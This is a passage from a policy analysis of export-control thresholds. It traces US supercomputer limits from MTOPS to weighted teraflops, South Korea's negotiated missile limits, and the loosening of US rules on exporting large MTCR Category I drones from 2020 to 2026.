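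GAO was in an awkward position when it criticised the increase to 190,000 in 2002, because the Commerce Department quoted GAO's own earlier finding that clusters had defeated the controls. GAO replied that a country relying on clusters still lost speed and had to put in more effort, and that the higher limit removed both disadvantages. This is a reasonable argument for keeping some control, but the law's supporters wanted more than delay and inconvenience.

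### The industry's case and the GAO reviews

Computer companies argued that any sale they had to refuse would go to a foreign rival, and that lost sales would reduce the research spending that the American military also depended on. There was little evidence that foreign rivals would take these sales. In 1998 GAO found three Japanese manufacturers that competed worldwide, along with one German and one British company that sold mainly in Europe. Two of the Japanese companies said they had sold nothing to tier 3 countries, and Japan, Germany and Britain all had export controls similar to the American ones. Tier 3 countries bought only about 6% of American high-performance computer exports between January 1996 and September 1997.

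The industry had a better argument about components. The United States barely controlled the sale of processors and circuit boards, so a buyer in China could assemble a powerful computer from American parts. GAO accepted in 1999 that this supply was growing. But American parts did not count as foreign availability, so officials relied on the claim that the machines were "widely available". The Defense Department said that four- and eight-processor systems would be produced in the millions, but an industry study it had used forecast about 550,000 four-processor systems and fewer than 200,000 eight-processor systems for 2000. Customers also had to go back to the manufacturer to add a Pentium III processor to an eight-processor server, so the seller had a chance to notice an upgrade.

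The 2002 increase had the weakest support. The promised 32-processor servers had not become widely available. GAO found only one manufacturer making them, Unisys, and a market research firm recorded no shipments in the first quarter of the year. Other companies planned to wait until 2003 or later, or had no plans to build one because they saw neither the software nor the market for it. Unisys's director of government affairs co-chaired the industry coalition whose letter had prompted the review, which was a good reason to check the forecast, though not evidence of bad faith. Senior Commerce officials told GAO that they lacked the resources for a formal study of foreign availability.

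The Commerce Department disputed much of this. It said the review had begun partly because most Wassenaar members wanted to remove computers from the control list. Other members nevertheless complained that Washington had given American exporters an advantage by raising its limit alone while theirs stayed at 28,000. Wassenaar soon followed, adopting a limit of 190,000 in December 2002, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). Japan had resisted an American increase ten years earlier, but the partners were now at least as keen as Washington to loosen the limits.

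GAO reviewed each major change from 1996 on and found much the same fault every time. Officials had described the market but had not assessed what the computers newly released from controls would do for foreign militaries. The reviews made that omission public but did not stop any increase in the limits. In 2002, GAO asked Congress to consider blocking further changes until the executive branch complied with the law. It later closed the recommendation as "not implemented".

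### The change to weighted teraflops

In April 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", which Wassenaar members had agreed on in December 2005. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) explained that MTOPS no longer separated ordinary computers from the specialised machines that mattered most to national security. Mass-market chips had gained fast circuits that process short numbers for video and sound, and counting these could double a chip's apparent power for scientific work. Vector computers, which apply one instruction to a row of numbers at once, scored too low by comparison.

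The new formula counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more:

- processor rate = 64-bit operations per cycle × clock frequency
- adjusted peak performance = the sum of every processor's rate × its weight

The weights, 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others, are a rough estimate of their relative performance on real programs. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT), where one WT is one trillion weighted operations per second.

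The eight-processor Pentium III server, which scored 12,250 MTOPS, scores only 0.0018 WT on this scale. Each chip performs one 64-bit operation per cycle, or 0.75 billion per second. Eight chips perform 6 billion, and multiplying by 0.3 gives 1.8 billion, or 0.0018 trillion. Without a licence, a buyer could have had about 126 of these chips in one shared-memory machine under the old limit and about 3,300 under the new one.

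The Pentium III is an extreme case because short-number arithmetic had inflated its old score. The bureau's own conversions of some smaller limits give a fairer comparison. It converted 6,500 MTOPS to 0.0015 WT and 12,000 MTOPS to 0.003 WT. At those rates, the old limit of 190,000 MTOPS would have become about 0.045 WT, so the new limit was about 16 times higher for ordinary chips. It was about three times higher even for a shared-memory vector machine that worked only on 64-bit numbers. The bureau called the change a relaxation and expected licence applications to fall by about 90%, which meant only six fewer in six months.

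The change therefore combined a better measure with a much higher limit. The better measure had solid support. The Defense and Energy departments had run benchmark tests in 2004, and officials and manufacturers had been calling MTOPS outdated for years. The limit was harder to check because, as GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold Does Not Fully* (2006) reports, the agencies had not documented how they chose 0.75 WT over the alternatives. Since 2002 the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers with extensive conditions, and 28 of them could now go to countries such as China and Russia without a licence or conditions. The Defense Department answered that analysing every military use was impractical when the technology changed so quickly, and that many of the exported machines were already becoming obsolete. GAO pointed out that a computer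 too old for the American government could still be useful to another country's military.

Even this increase was modest compared with the growth in the fastest machines' speed. The Top500 leader reached 281 trillion calculations per second in November 2005, about 39 times the record of four years earlier, while the limit for ordinary chips had risen about 16-fold. The bureau chose 0.75 WT partly because Chinese clusters were already on the Top500 list, and a licence requirement could not have taken those away. But the higher limit removed conditions on individual sales that had at least let American officials know where the machines were.

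Wassenaar members have kept the formula and continued to raise the limit, which had reached 29 WT by 2018 and later rose to 70 WT, more than 90 times the 2006 figure. The formula ignores the low-precision arithmetic on which AI chips mostly rely, so the chip controls of 2022 needed a different measure.

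## 2001 to 2019: Allies, refused buyers and rival makers test the missile limits

The missile regime's figures never rose as the computer limit had, so governments and companies that found them too strict had to find other ways around them. South Korea negotiated with Washington over its own missile limits until all of them were lifted. Middle Eastern buyers whom the United States had refused bought Chinese drones, and American manufacturers cited those lost sales as a reason to relax the rule.

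### South Korea bargains its limits away

The MTCR restricts what its members export, not the missiles they build for themselves. South Korea's own missiles came under separate guidelines that it agreed with the United States in 1979 and both governments kept secret. Seoul accepted the limits in return for American missile technology. South Korea's nuclear weapons programme had ended only a few years earlier, and *U.S. Lifts Missile Limits on South Korea* (Kim, 2021) explains that Washington wanted to prevent the country from building a nuclear force. *South Korea Regains Missile Sovereignty* (Yang) adds that Washington also feared a regional arms race.

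| Date | Maximum range | Maximum payload |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 180 km | 500 kg |
| January 2001 | 300 km | 500 kg |
| October 2012 | 800 km | 500 kg |
| November 2017 | 800 km | no limit |
| May 2021 | no limit | no limit |

In 2001 South Korea had to join the MTCR to be allowed longer-range missiles, according to NTI's *South Korea Missile Overview*. Its new range and payload limits matched the Category I threshold exactly. The regime gained another missile maker, but on easier terms than those set for applicants in 1993, who had to give up "offensive" ballistic missiles.

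The 2012 increase to 800 km allowed South Korean missiles to reach all of North Korea from as far south as Daegu. South Korean officials had hoped for 1,000 km, which would have covered almost all of the North from the island of Jeju. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Solid Ambitions* (2020), Seoul wanted to be able to strike back with its own missiles after North Korea sank a South Korean warship and shelled Yeonpyeong Island in 2010. NTI instead links the agreement to a North Korean rocket launch in 2012.

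The limit on South Korea's missile payloads ended after North Korea's sixth nuclear test, according to Defense News' *US lifts missile restrictions on South Korea, ending range and warhead limits* (2021). South Korea was developing heavier conventional warheads that could destroy tunnels and buried command posts.

Without a payload limit, South Korea could also technically comply with the 800 km range limit while owning a missile that would exceed it with a lighter warhead. The Hyunmoo-4, first tested in 2020, reportedly carries 2,000 kg over 800 km. If its empty body weighs 2,000 kg and its exhaust speed is 2,300 metres per second, then by the simplified formulas used earlier for trading payload against range, it would fly about 1,100 km with 1,000 kg and about 1,330 km with 500 kg. The real masses are not public, but the Carnegie Endowment also puts its range with half the payload above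 1,000 km, and thought such heavy-payload missiles could still technically comply with the limit.

North Korean attacks and tests had less to do with the last two changes. In July 2020 the two governments agreed that South Korea could build solid-fuel space rockets, which it wanted for launching small surveillance satellites. A South Korean official compared using a liquid-fuel rocket for this to delivering a dish of noodles in a ten-ton truck. Solid fuel also suits military missiles, because crews can launch them with little preparation. In May 2021 Presidents Biden and Moon ended the guidelines at a summit in Washington. South Korea had agreed in March to pay more towards the alliance, and at the summit its companies pledged to invest more than $25 billion in the United States. Kim does not say that either was offered in exchange for ending the guidelines, but the missile limit had become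 one item in a much wider negotiation.

Compared with the growth of North Korea's forces, the changes to South Korea's missile limits look like updating. The North had not yet flight-tested a Scud in 1979, and by late 2017 it had tested six nuclear devices. But the limits were originally meant to keep South Korea from building a plausible nuclear delivery system, and the changes look like erosion of that purpose, because a missile designed for very heavy conventional warheads can also carry a crude nuclear one. The concern remained in 2020, when the Carnegie Endowment noted that the South Korean government was not seeking nuclear weapons but that South Koreans were again debating whether to build them.

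The United States had also lost much of its leverage. In 1979 it could offer technology that South Korea lacked, but by 2017 South Korea was building advanced missiles itself. American restrictions had encouraged South Korea to rely on Russian suppliers for space technology, according to CSIS's *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform*.

### Who could buy American drones

The MTCR guidelines apply equally to armed and unarmed drones, but American officials were much more reluctant to sell armed ones. Britain armed its Reapers in 2007, and ten years later it was still the only country the United States had exported armed drones to, according to Horowitz (2017). Italy bought unarmed Reapers in 2011 and later got approval to arm them. France armed its Reapers in 2019.

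Other accounts differ on when Italy and Spain armed their drones. A 2018 report by the research organisation RAND counted Italy, Spain and Britain among the countries with armed versions, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *The world may soon be awash in advanced, lethal drones*. *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025), by the British campaign group Drone Wars, says that Italy, Spain and the Netherlands armed their drones only in the previous two years. RAND may have counted countries that had permission to arm their drones but had not yet done so. All these buyers belonged to both NATO and the MTCR.

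Jordan, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia also asked for American drones, and Washington refused. Reuters' *Trump aims to sidestep another arms pact to sell more US drones* (2020) cites American officials and an industry executive who said the MTCR had ruled out sales of armed drones to Jordan and the UAE. The UAE could buy only unarmed models, even though the United States regularly sold it more advanced weapons such as fighter jets.

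All three countries then bought Chinese drones, as did Egypt and Iraq, according to *How Washington's Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality* (Dent and Rumley, 2025). Popular models included the Wing Loong, which resembles the American Predator, and the CH-4, which can fly for at least 14 hours carrying anti-armour missiles. Satellite photographs showed CH-4s at a Saudi airbase near the UAE's American-made Predators. China also agreed to set up a factory in Saudi Arabia to produce up to 300 drones.

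The missile threshold does not explain the Emirati case well. The United States had already decided that the UAE could have the aircraft but refused to supply the weapons, and fitting weapons to a drone does not by itself change its MTCR category. Washington's concerns about how a buyer would use an armed drone, or whether it could protect the technology, were separate from range and payload.

### The 2015 and 2018 policies, and India

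The Obama administration set out its conditions for drone exports in 2015. Buyers had to follow international law, including human rights law, and could not use the drones for unlawful surveillance or unlawful force against their own people. In Majalla's *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, the political scientists Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann note that the United States could enforce its conditions by cutting off spare parts and ammunition.

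The Trump administration replaced this policy in April 2018. The new one let companies sell armed drones to foreign governments without going through the Pentagon. It also reclassified drones with laser designators, which mark targets for guided weapons, as unarmed. Horowitz and Schwartz thought the new policy's effect would depend on how strictly officials applied it, and pointed out that the 2015 policy was also supposed to make exports easier. The 2018 policy kept the American commitment to the MTCR, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020), so Reapers still faced a strong presumption of denial.

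India was one of the countries whose rocket programmes had worried the regime's founders, but it later became a member and a prospective buyer of American drones. Italy held up India's application to join because it was angry about India's arrest of two Italian servicemen (Alberque and Wright, *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*, 2021). India joined in 2016. Membership does not entitle a country to buy Category I systems, but in June 2017 President Trump decided to sell India the Guardian, a maritime patrol version of the Reaper. CNAS's *Time for US to treat modern drones like aircraft, not missiles* (2017) called this a significant shift in policy.

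The purchase still took years. In 2020 the American secretaries of state and defense were pressing India to buy armed drones, and the two countries agreed on a sale only later. The presumption of denial cannot explain this delay, because Washington had already decided to sell.

### Did the regime hand the market to others?

Linden Blue, chief executive of General Atomics, the American company that makes the Predator and Reaper, argued in 2017 that a lost drone sale costs much more than the aircraft. In C4ISRNET's *Strict export regulations may be costing US industry billions in foreign sales*, he says the rival that wins it gains a customer for at least 20 years and builds up a supply and repair network. He had an obvious interest in looser rules, but the argument is plausible because a military that has trained its crews on one system has good reason to keep buying it.

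Sales figures show that the United States lost its early lead in drone exports. Until the 2010s, it and Israel were the main exporters of large military drones. China then delivered 220 drones to 16 countries in about ten years, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures cited in the University of Pennsylvania's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You*. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) counts 69 sales of armed drones by Turkey, China and the United States from 2018 to September 2023. Turkey made 65% of them (about 45), China 26% (about 18) and the United States 8% (about 6). These totals leave out Israel.

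Turkey's success weakens the manufacturers' case. Dent and Rumley write that China and Turkey had "no such scruples" about the missile regime, but Turkey has been a member since 1997. Its best-selling drone, the Bayraktar TB2, carries about 150 kg, less than a third of the Category I payload threshold. The presumption of denial therefore didn't apply to it, and wouldn't have applied to a comparable American drone. CNAS attributes Turkey's success to low prices, quick delivery and good publicity from the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. By 2021 Turkey had overtaken China, which is outside the regime, as the largest supplier.

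China says the drones it exports also fall just below Category I. If so, the United States could have offered the same buyers similar drones under case-by-case review. The Predator was one possibility, but its category was disputed. The missile threshold was a more serious obstacle to selling the much larger Reaper, which many buyers preferred.

Chinese drones also came with fewer conditions. A retired Chinese general said one of China's main advantages as an arms seller was that it made no demands about buyers' internal policies. Moving the missile threshold would not have removed that advantage unless Washington had also dropped its own rules on human rights and on how buyers could use the drones.

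Israel fits the manufacturers' argument better in one respect. It is outside the MTCR but has said that it follows the guidelines, and the RAND report found that export controls had blocked both Israeli and American sales to Jordan, the UAE and Saudi Arabia. China could therefore sell to some rich customers because other suppliers did not. But CNAS found that the United States rarely exported armed drones even after it relaxed its treatment of slower models in 2020. American companies probably lost some valuable sales of large drones in the Gulf because of the Category I rule, but the rule explains little of Turkey's success.

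### Two studies of how drones spread

In *Who's prone to drone?*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) built a dataset covering 1994 to 2019 to test whether security threats, type of government and the pursuit of international status affected which countries sought armed drones and which got them. Whether a country was a democracy had no significant effect from 1994 to 2010, but from 2011 to 2019 non-democracies were significantly more likely both to seek armed drones and to get them. Countries seeking status were also more likely to pursue armed drones.

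The authors attribute the change after 2010 to China's entry into the market, which made armed drones much easier for non-democracies to buy. According to their figures in Majalla, only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011, and 18 more countries acquired them by the end of 2019. Eleven of the 18 bought from China, and nine of those eleven were non-democracies at the time. Non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones in this period.

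This is good evidence that American restraint did not stop the spread of armed drones, but weaker evidence that more American sales would have reduced it. A Gulf state able to buy Reapers might have bought fewer Chinese drones, but other countries would have gained a supplier. The paper predicted that a looser American policy would make armed drones spread faster while reducing the advantage non-democracies had enjoyed.

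In its defence authorisation act for 2017, Congress asked for an assessment of the largest drones. Nacouzi, Williams and colleagues (2018) carried it out at RAND for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in *Assessment of the proliferation of certain remotely piloted aircraft systems*. They had to estimate how far Category I drones had spread, what threat this posed, how it affected allied forces, and whether the presumption of denial had helped.

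RAND found that ten countries operated Category I drones and more than 15 others had models just below the threshold. It expected the number to grow, mainly because of sales by China, Israel and the UAE, all outside the regime. The drones could carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but RAND thought adversaries were more likely to use them to watch American forces before a war. Iran was already using large drones to monitor the US Navy in the Persian Gulf.

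That finding weakens the case for treating these drones like nuclear missiles, but their spread could still do harm. RAND nevertheless did not object to looser American export rules. It argued that large drones were already spreading, and that allies who bought them elsewhere might find it harder to operate alongside American forces. Rachel Stohl, a drone policy expert at the Stimson Center in Washington, told a conference that other countries' sales were no reason for the United States to abandon its safeguards.

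The RAND report also cited a forecast that the drone market would double from $6 billion in 2015 to $12 billion in 2025. The forecast is a poor guide to what the missile threshold cost American companies, because it covers commercial drones as well as military ones of every size. Stohl said in 2020 that demand was moving towards smaller drones outside Category I, according to Kimball.

### The proposal to exempt slower drones

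In October 2017, at the MTCR's annual meeting in Dublin, American officials presented a paper that suggested adding speed to the tests of range and payload. Drones slower than a certain limit would move from Category I to Category II. Drone Wars (2017) reported that British officials told campaigners it was only a discussion paper and that the technical talks might take several years. The speed was not settled, but Defense News' *Here's how the Trump administration could make it easier to sell military* (2017) reported a limit of 650 km/h.

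Most American military drones would have fallen below that limit. The Reaper cruises at about 370 km/h, and the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, at about 575 km/h. Experimental jet-powered combat drones such as the X-47B were faster and would have stayed in Category I. Companies also wanted the limit high enough to include a new generation of fast helicopters that might one day fly without a crew.

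By the time the United States made a formal proposal in March 2018, the limit had become 800 km/h, according to the New Paradigms Forum. Part of the difference may come from how speed was measured. The proposal used an aircraft's maximum permitted speed, which is higher than its cruising speed.

Speed alone could not separate drones from missiles. Many cruise missiles fly at around 800 to 900 km/h, not far above the proposed limit, and a slow drone can also be flown into a target. The American proposal therefore defined "cruise missile" and kept everything that met the definition in Category I. It also left the rules on factories and production technology unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service.

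Christopher Ford, the State Department official in charge of the effort, argued for the change at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. Ford (2019), in *The Case for Reforming the Missile Technology Control Regime*, said the technical limits dated from the 1980s and now covered many drones of little use for delivering nuclear weapons. Members were refusing to sell these drones while less scrupulous suppliers sold them freely. He warned that the regime might break apart if it could not adapt.

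Some independent experts agreed with at least part of this. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argued that Predators and Reapers are less suitable than missiles for delivering weapons of mass destruction, and that crewed combat aircraft, which the regime exempts, are much more capable. Horowitz called it "fundamentally incoherent" to treat drones as missiles and thought a speed limit was a practical solution.

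Vann Van Diepen, the former State Department official, was more worried about the precedent. He warned in February 2018 that if members relaxed the rule for large drones because militaries used them with conventional weapons, they might later do the same for conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles. South Korea had made a similar case for heavy conventional warheads months earlier. Schörnig (2017) argued in *Preserve Past Achievements!* that drones should stay under the existing rules until governments had agreed on a broader replacement. Ford's argument was strong for slow surveillance aircraft, but the exemption would also have covered armed drones, and critics had reason to ask which rules would govern those sales afterwards.

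The United States promoted the proposal for more than two years, at five meetings of technical experts, two full meetings of the regime and many bilateral talks. It revised the details several times to address other members' concerns. Brockmann reports in *The multilateral export control regimes* that the regime could not hold its annual meeting in 2018 because no member volunteered to host and chair it. At the next annual meeting, in Auckland in October 2019, members agreed on small technical changes to the list, such as how it describes missile steering systems, but not on drones.

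The regime's discussions are confidential, so it is not publicly known which members opposed the exemption. Ford (2020), in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports Under the MTCR*, said only that many members supported it and some delayed it, and he accused "at least one" of opposing whatever the United States suggested. Russia is the most likely opponent. Horowitz said in 2017 that Russia might block the change because of its poor relations with Washington. Balmforth and Tétrault-Farber reported that in June 2020 its foreign ministry said American plans to relax the drone rules unilaterally would deal the regime a severe blow. That statement does not prove how Russia acted in the earlier talks. Close American allies also objected to the United States acting alone, according to Shephard Media's *Allies remonstrated with US on new UAV export policy*, but some of them may have supported a change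 that all members agreed to.

The consensus rule let a single member block a change for reasons unrelated to missiles, as Italy had done with India's application. Alberque and Wright also blame conflicts between members' commercial and security interests, and poor communication between technical experts and political decision-makers. The experts could discuss how to measure an aircraft's speed but could not settle whether the United States should be free to sell more armed drones.

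Horowitz told Defense News in December 2017 that the United States could adopt the speed limit alone if Russia blocked it, and the United States did so in July 2020.

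## 2020 to 2026: The United States reclassifies large drones

On 24 July 2020 President Trump adopted the speed limit for American exports that the regime's members had not agreed to. Ortagus (2020), in *Trump Administration Approves Updated Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Export Policy*, announced that the United States would treat Category I drones with a maximum airspeed below 800 km/h as if they were in Category II. The United States loosened its policy again in January and September 2025. These changes affected how one member applied the MTCR, but the MTCR's text stayed the same, and a drone able to carry 500 kg over 300 km is still Category I.

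| Item above the Category I line | Before July 2020 | From July 2020 | From January 2025 | From September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone slower than 800 km/h | Presumption of denial | Case by case | No change | Case by case, like a fighter jet |
| Faster combat drone | Presumption of denial | No change | More flexibility for close partners | Case by case, like a fighter jet |
| Ballistic or cruise missile | Presumption of denial | No change | More flexibility for close partners | No change |
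| Space launcher | Presumption of denial | No change | Case by case for vetted partners | No change |
| Complete factory | Banned | No change | No change | No change |

### The 800 km/h rule

The 2020 policy applied to the State Department's licences for military drones and the Commerce Department's for civil ones, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S. Eases Export Controls on Drones*. Commerce put its part into law on 12 January 2021, eight days before President Trump left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Change to the License Review Policy for Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS)* (2021) added a note to the missile section of the export regulations. Under the note, applications for these slower drones "will not be subject to a policy of denial". Officials instead consider whether the export would support weapons of mass destruction or military activities contrary to American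 security, and whether it might be diverted to such uses. The note also covers controlled parts and production equipment for such drones, including those made by foreign companies.

The bureau expected only about 20 more applications a year, because few American civil drones were large enough for the change to matter. The change therefore mostly affected military sales.

Christopher Ford, who had led the failed talks with other members, set out the legal case in a paper republished by the New Paradigms Forum. Ford thought most members had mistaken the guidelines' presumption against export for a ban. A government can overcome a presumption, he argued, just as courts presume defendants innocent and still convict some of them. The guidelines leave each export to the seller's "sole and sovereign judgement", and the rule on factories is the closest they come to a prohibition.

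He was right that members had always been free to approve a Category I sale, but his comparison with a trial is weak. A court overcomes the presumption of innocence for one defendant at a time, on evidence about that defendant, whereas the 2020 policy overcame the presumption of denial for a whole class of aircraft before anyone had applied to export one. The Commerce Department justified the change by pointing out that these drones mostly do surveillance and commercial work. That is hard to reconcile with the guidelines, which allow Category I exports only on "rare occasions" and apply the presumption of denial whatever the item's purpose.

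In practice the change had less effect than either side expected. Tom Karako of CSIS writes in *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* that the administration let the State Department's nonproliferation offices draft the detailed guidance, and that the new process added delays and conditions. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates bought MQ-9Bs, a newer version of the Reaper, in 2020, but Washington put the deliveries on hold over security concerns, according to The Washington Times (2025).

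### January 2025: missiles and space launchers for close partners

President Biden kept the 2020 drone policy and, in his last weeks in office, loosened the treatment of other Category I items. In a memorandum of 3 January 2025, he told officials to use "increased flexibility" when reviewing exports of certain Category I missiles, drones and space launchers to partners with strong export controls, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). They could also consider space launch exports case by case for vetted partner programmes. The memorandum did not itself change the export regulations.

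Much of what the new policy relaxed came from a 1993 American policy that was stricter than the MTCR guidelines. Van Diepen explains in *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy* that the United States had generally supported only those missile and space programmes in member countries that it was already helping before 1987. In practice these were French and British strategic missiles and European and Japanese space launchers. The United States had also refused all Category I exports to countries outside the regime, but the new policy apparently ended that ban.

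The memorandum still excluded complete factories for Category I systems and kept a general policy against helping countries outside the regime develop or acquire Category I military missiles. Those countries gained mainly in drones and space launchers.

The White House did not name the eligible partners. CSIS inferred that Australia and Britain qualified, because the fact sheet mentioned AUKUS, their defence partnership with the United States. India was another possibility, since the national security adviser had announced the policy on a visit there. Karako considers this change broader in principle than either of President Trump's, because it covered missiles as well as drones. In autumn 2025, however, he could not tell whether officials had put it into practice.

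### September 2025: drones reviewed like fighter jets

On 15 September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review requests for drones much as it reviews requests for manned fighter aircraft. Stone and Catchpole (2025), in *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports*, gave the F-16 as an example of such a fighter.

The department published no speed limit with the new policy. In 2020 officials had promised to keep restricting "advanced unmanned combat aerial vehicles", the fast jet drones that most resemble fighters. Karako took the 2025 policy to cover all drones, but the National Law Review's *U.S. Department of State Eases Military Drone Export Review Policy* (2025) noted that officials had not said which models qualified, or how they would treat subsystems and loitering munitions, which are drones that circle before diving into a target.

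The announcement did not change any regulations. The list of controlled weapons stayed the same, as did the Commerce Department's rules for civil drones, including the 2021 note with its 800 km/h limit. A large civil drone that flies at 850 km/h therefore still formally faces a presumption of denial, while a military drone of the same size and speed may not. Four months later, Commerce made a similar switch to case-by-case review for some AI chips bound for China, but it did so by amending its regulations.

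The new policy matters most for "foreign military sales", in which the American government itself sells weapons to another government. These sales generally need no export licence, so the State Department's review policy is the main control on them within the executive branch.

### What reviewers still weigh

The US government still reviews every drone sale case by case under the Conventional Arms Transfer Policy, the president's general policy on arms exports. Reviewers consider American security, regional stability, the buyer's record on human rights and the laws of war, and the risk that someone will misuse the weapon or pass it on. According to the Congressional Research Service, they also consider nonproliferation. The Arms Export Control Act separately requires them to consider whether a sale would contribute to an arms race or to weapons of mass destruction.

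The MTCR's tests for Category II items still apply, including one for the risk that terrorists could obtain the item. The 1993 rule on intended use also remains, so officials must presume that they will refuse to export a drone of any size or speed if they judge that the buyer intends to use it to deliver weapons of mass destruction.

Ford said in 2020 that officials would rate a buyer higher if it had strong export controls, was a treaty ally, had fought alongside American forces or had used American weapons responsibly. A buyer of an unarmed drone would have to promise not to arm it without American permission. Under a 2018 policy, buyers of Category I drones must also consult the US government periodically about how they use them.

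These constraints are real, but most depend on the judgement of the administration in office. The comparison with fighters also became more permissive about a year later. On 17 September 2026 the State Department approved a possible sale of F-35s to Saudi Arabia, according to Reuters' *US clears way for $24.3 billion fighter jet sale to Saudi Arabia* (2026). Reviewers will find it hard to explain why a buyer that qualifies for America's most advanced export fighter should not have a Reaper. *Saudi Arabia notches win with F-35 sale* (Morganbesser, 2026) reported that the sale still had to go through congressional review and would probably meet opposition there.

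### Where the pressure came from

The 2020 change followed years of lobbying by large American weapons manufacturers, according to Kimball. General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, had the most to gain. In February 2025 its president, David Alexander, said that a Saudi purchase of MQ-9Bs could bring tens of thousands of American jobs, according to AIAA's *General Atomics Preparing for Massive MQ-9B Sale to Saudi Arabia* (2025). Breaking Defense's *Saudi Arabia in talks to buy as many as 200 MQ-9 drones* (2025) reports that by May the company was discussing a package of up to 200 aircraft with Riyadh and the White House. The talks were part of the $142 billion in arms deals that President Trump announced during his Gulf visit that month.

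Stone and Catchpole reported that the September policy cleared the way for Saudi Arabia to buy the more than 100 MQ-9s it had requested that spring. This is the clearest link between a particular customer and any of the three changes, though it does not prove that the request caused the change. The State Department told congressional committees in a note on 3 September 2025, quoted by Kuramitsu, that the policy would help it handle requests more efficiently, "opening new markets for the U.S."

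Officials also cited rival suppliers each time they changed drone policy, emphasising China in 2020 and both China and Turkey in 2025. The argument fits China better than Turkey, whose best-selling drone is too small for Category I.

Allied rearmament was the main reason for the January 2025 guidance. The White House said the policy would strengthen allied defences and the American arms industry. CSIS points out that the war in Ukraine had exposed shortages of solid rocket motors and artillery shells. Allies could help fill such gaps, it argues, if they could make American weapons or develop new ones jointly.

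### What the United States has sold

In November 2025, two months after the September announcement, Alexander said the Saudi drone deal was "still in [the] works", according to Breaking Defense's *Saudis could buy up to 200 CCA drones, in addition to MQ-9s*. The deal had grown by then, and Army Recognition's *General Atomics confirms talks with Saudi Arabia for up to 130 MQ-9B* put it at up to 130 MQ-9Bs and 200 Gambits, a type of drone designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. If the Gambit is large enough for Category I, it is the kind of aircraft that the 2020 policy deliberately kept under the presumption of denial.

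In 2026 the State Department approved several other large arms sales to Saudi Arabia. In July it cleared $1.96 billion of weapons, including up to 20,000 guided rockets, according to Naharnet's *US approves nearly $2 billion in weapons sales to Saudi Arabia* (2026). Singsit (2026), in *US approves $5.75bn JDAM-ER, tank engine sales to Saudi Arabia*, reported approvals for guided bombs and tank engines in September. Approval of the F-35, a stealth fighter, followed later that month. A year after the change that was supposed to unlock the drone deal, the department had not announced approval of any MQ-9 sale to Saudi Arabia.

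According to Dent and Rumley, the United States approved the sale of eight MQ-9Bs to Qatar in March 2025, six months before the fighter-jet policy. So the earlier rules already allowed a sale to a Gulf state outside the regime when the administration wanted one.

Two NATO allies, Germany and Italy, also ordered large American drones in 2026. The NATO Support and Procurement Agency signed a contract on 12 January to buy eight MQ-9Bs for Germany (General Atomics, *Germany Buys Eight MQ-9B SeaGuardian RPA Through NSPA*, 2026). Italy ordered two more Reapers in September, for delivery at the end of 2027 (General Atomics, *Italy Orders Two More MQ-9A Block 5 Reapers*, 2026). The United States had exported Category I drones to both countries before, so these orders are poor evidence that the new policy had an effect. Shephard's *How the evolving MQ-9B is opening new markets for GA-ASI* counted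 $12 billion of MQ-9B deals by July 2026, but that total is also poor evidence because it includes contracts from before the change.

Other MTCR members' reactions are hard to trace because they discuss such matters in private. In July 2020 the American government said it looked forward to all of them "joining us in adopting this new standard", according to Janes. Russia and some close American allies objected to the unilateral change that year. The Congressional Research Service's September 2025 account mentions no other member that had adopted the standard. The National Law Review wrote later that month that the regime's response to the latest change was yet to be seen.

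### Updating or erosion?

The 2020 change was arguably an update. It exempted slower aircraft from the presumption of denial but kept it for the most dangerous systems, which were cruise missiles, hypersonic vehicles and advanced combat drones. The September 2025 policy is harder to defend as an update because it appears to cover the fastest drones as well. If it does, even the most advanced drones the United States makes would fall under ordinary arms sales rules.

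In 2020 officials could draw on a 2018 security assessment in which RAND had not objected to looser American rules. RAND did not settle whether 800 km/h was the right limit, and the Congressional Research Service still describes the effect of speed on proliferation as unclear. For the 2025 policy, the State Department publicly cited market access, faster sales and the growing use of drones in war. These may be good reasons to sell, but they do not address how a Saudi fleet of 130 large drones would affect Iran's missile programme or the kingdom's other neighbours.

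It is too early to say whether refusals have fallen. The government does not publish a count of refused drone requests, and before 2020 many companies probably expected a refusal and did not apply. The Emirati and Qatari cases show that officials can delay a sale for years even without a presumption of denial. So far the policy has had more effect on what buyers can request than on what they have received.

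In 2026 the Commerce Department loosened controls on small drones but left the missile threshold unchanged. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) let companies export commercial drones with less than an hour's flight time to most Wassenaar members without a licence, because foreign makers widely sold similar ones. In August it raised the limit to three hours for drones with a range under 300 km and dropped the licence requirement for most destinations, according to Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*. Drones with a range of 300 km or more stayed under missile controls, and those that could also carry 500 kg remained ineligible for the licence exception open to some close partners.

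### The debate over going further

Critics worry most about precedent. When the 2020 policy came out, Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center said it "allows others to ignore international restraints", and Senator Bob Menendez called it reckless because it made sales to human rights abusers more likely. The MTCR depends on members interpreting a non-binding text in similar ways. If the United States can set aside the presumption for drones because they are useful in conventional war, another government can do the same for a missile it wants to sell to a friendly country.

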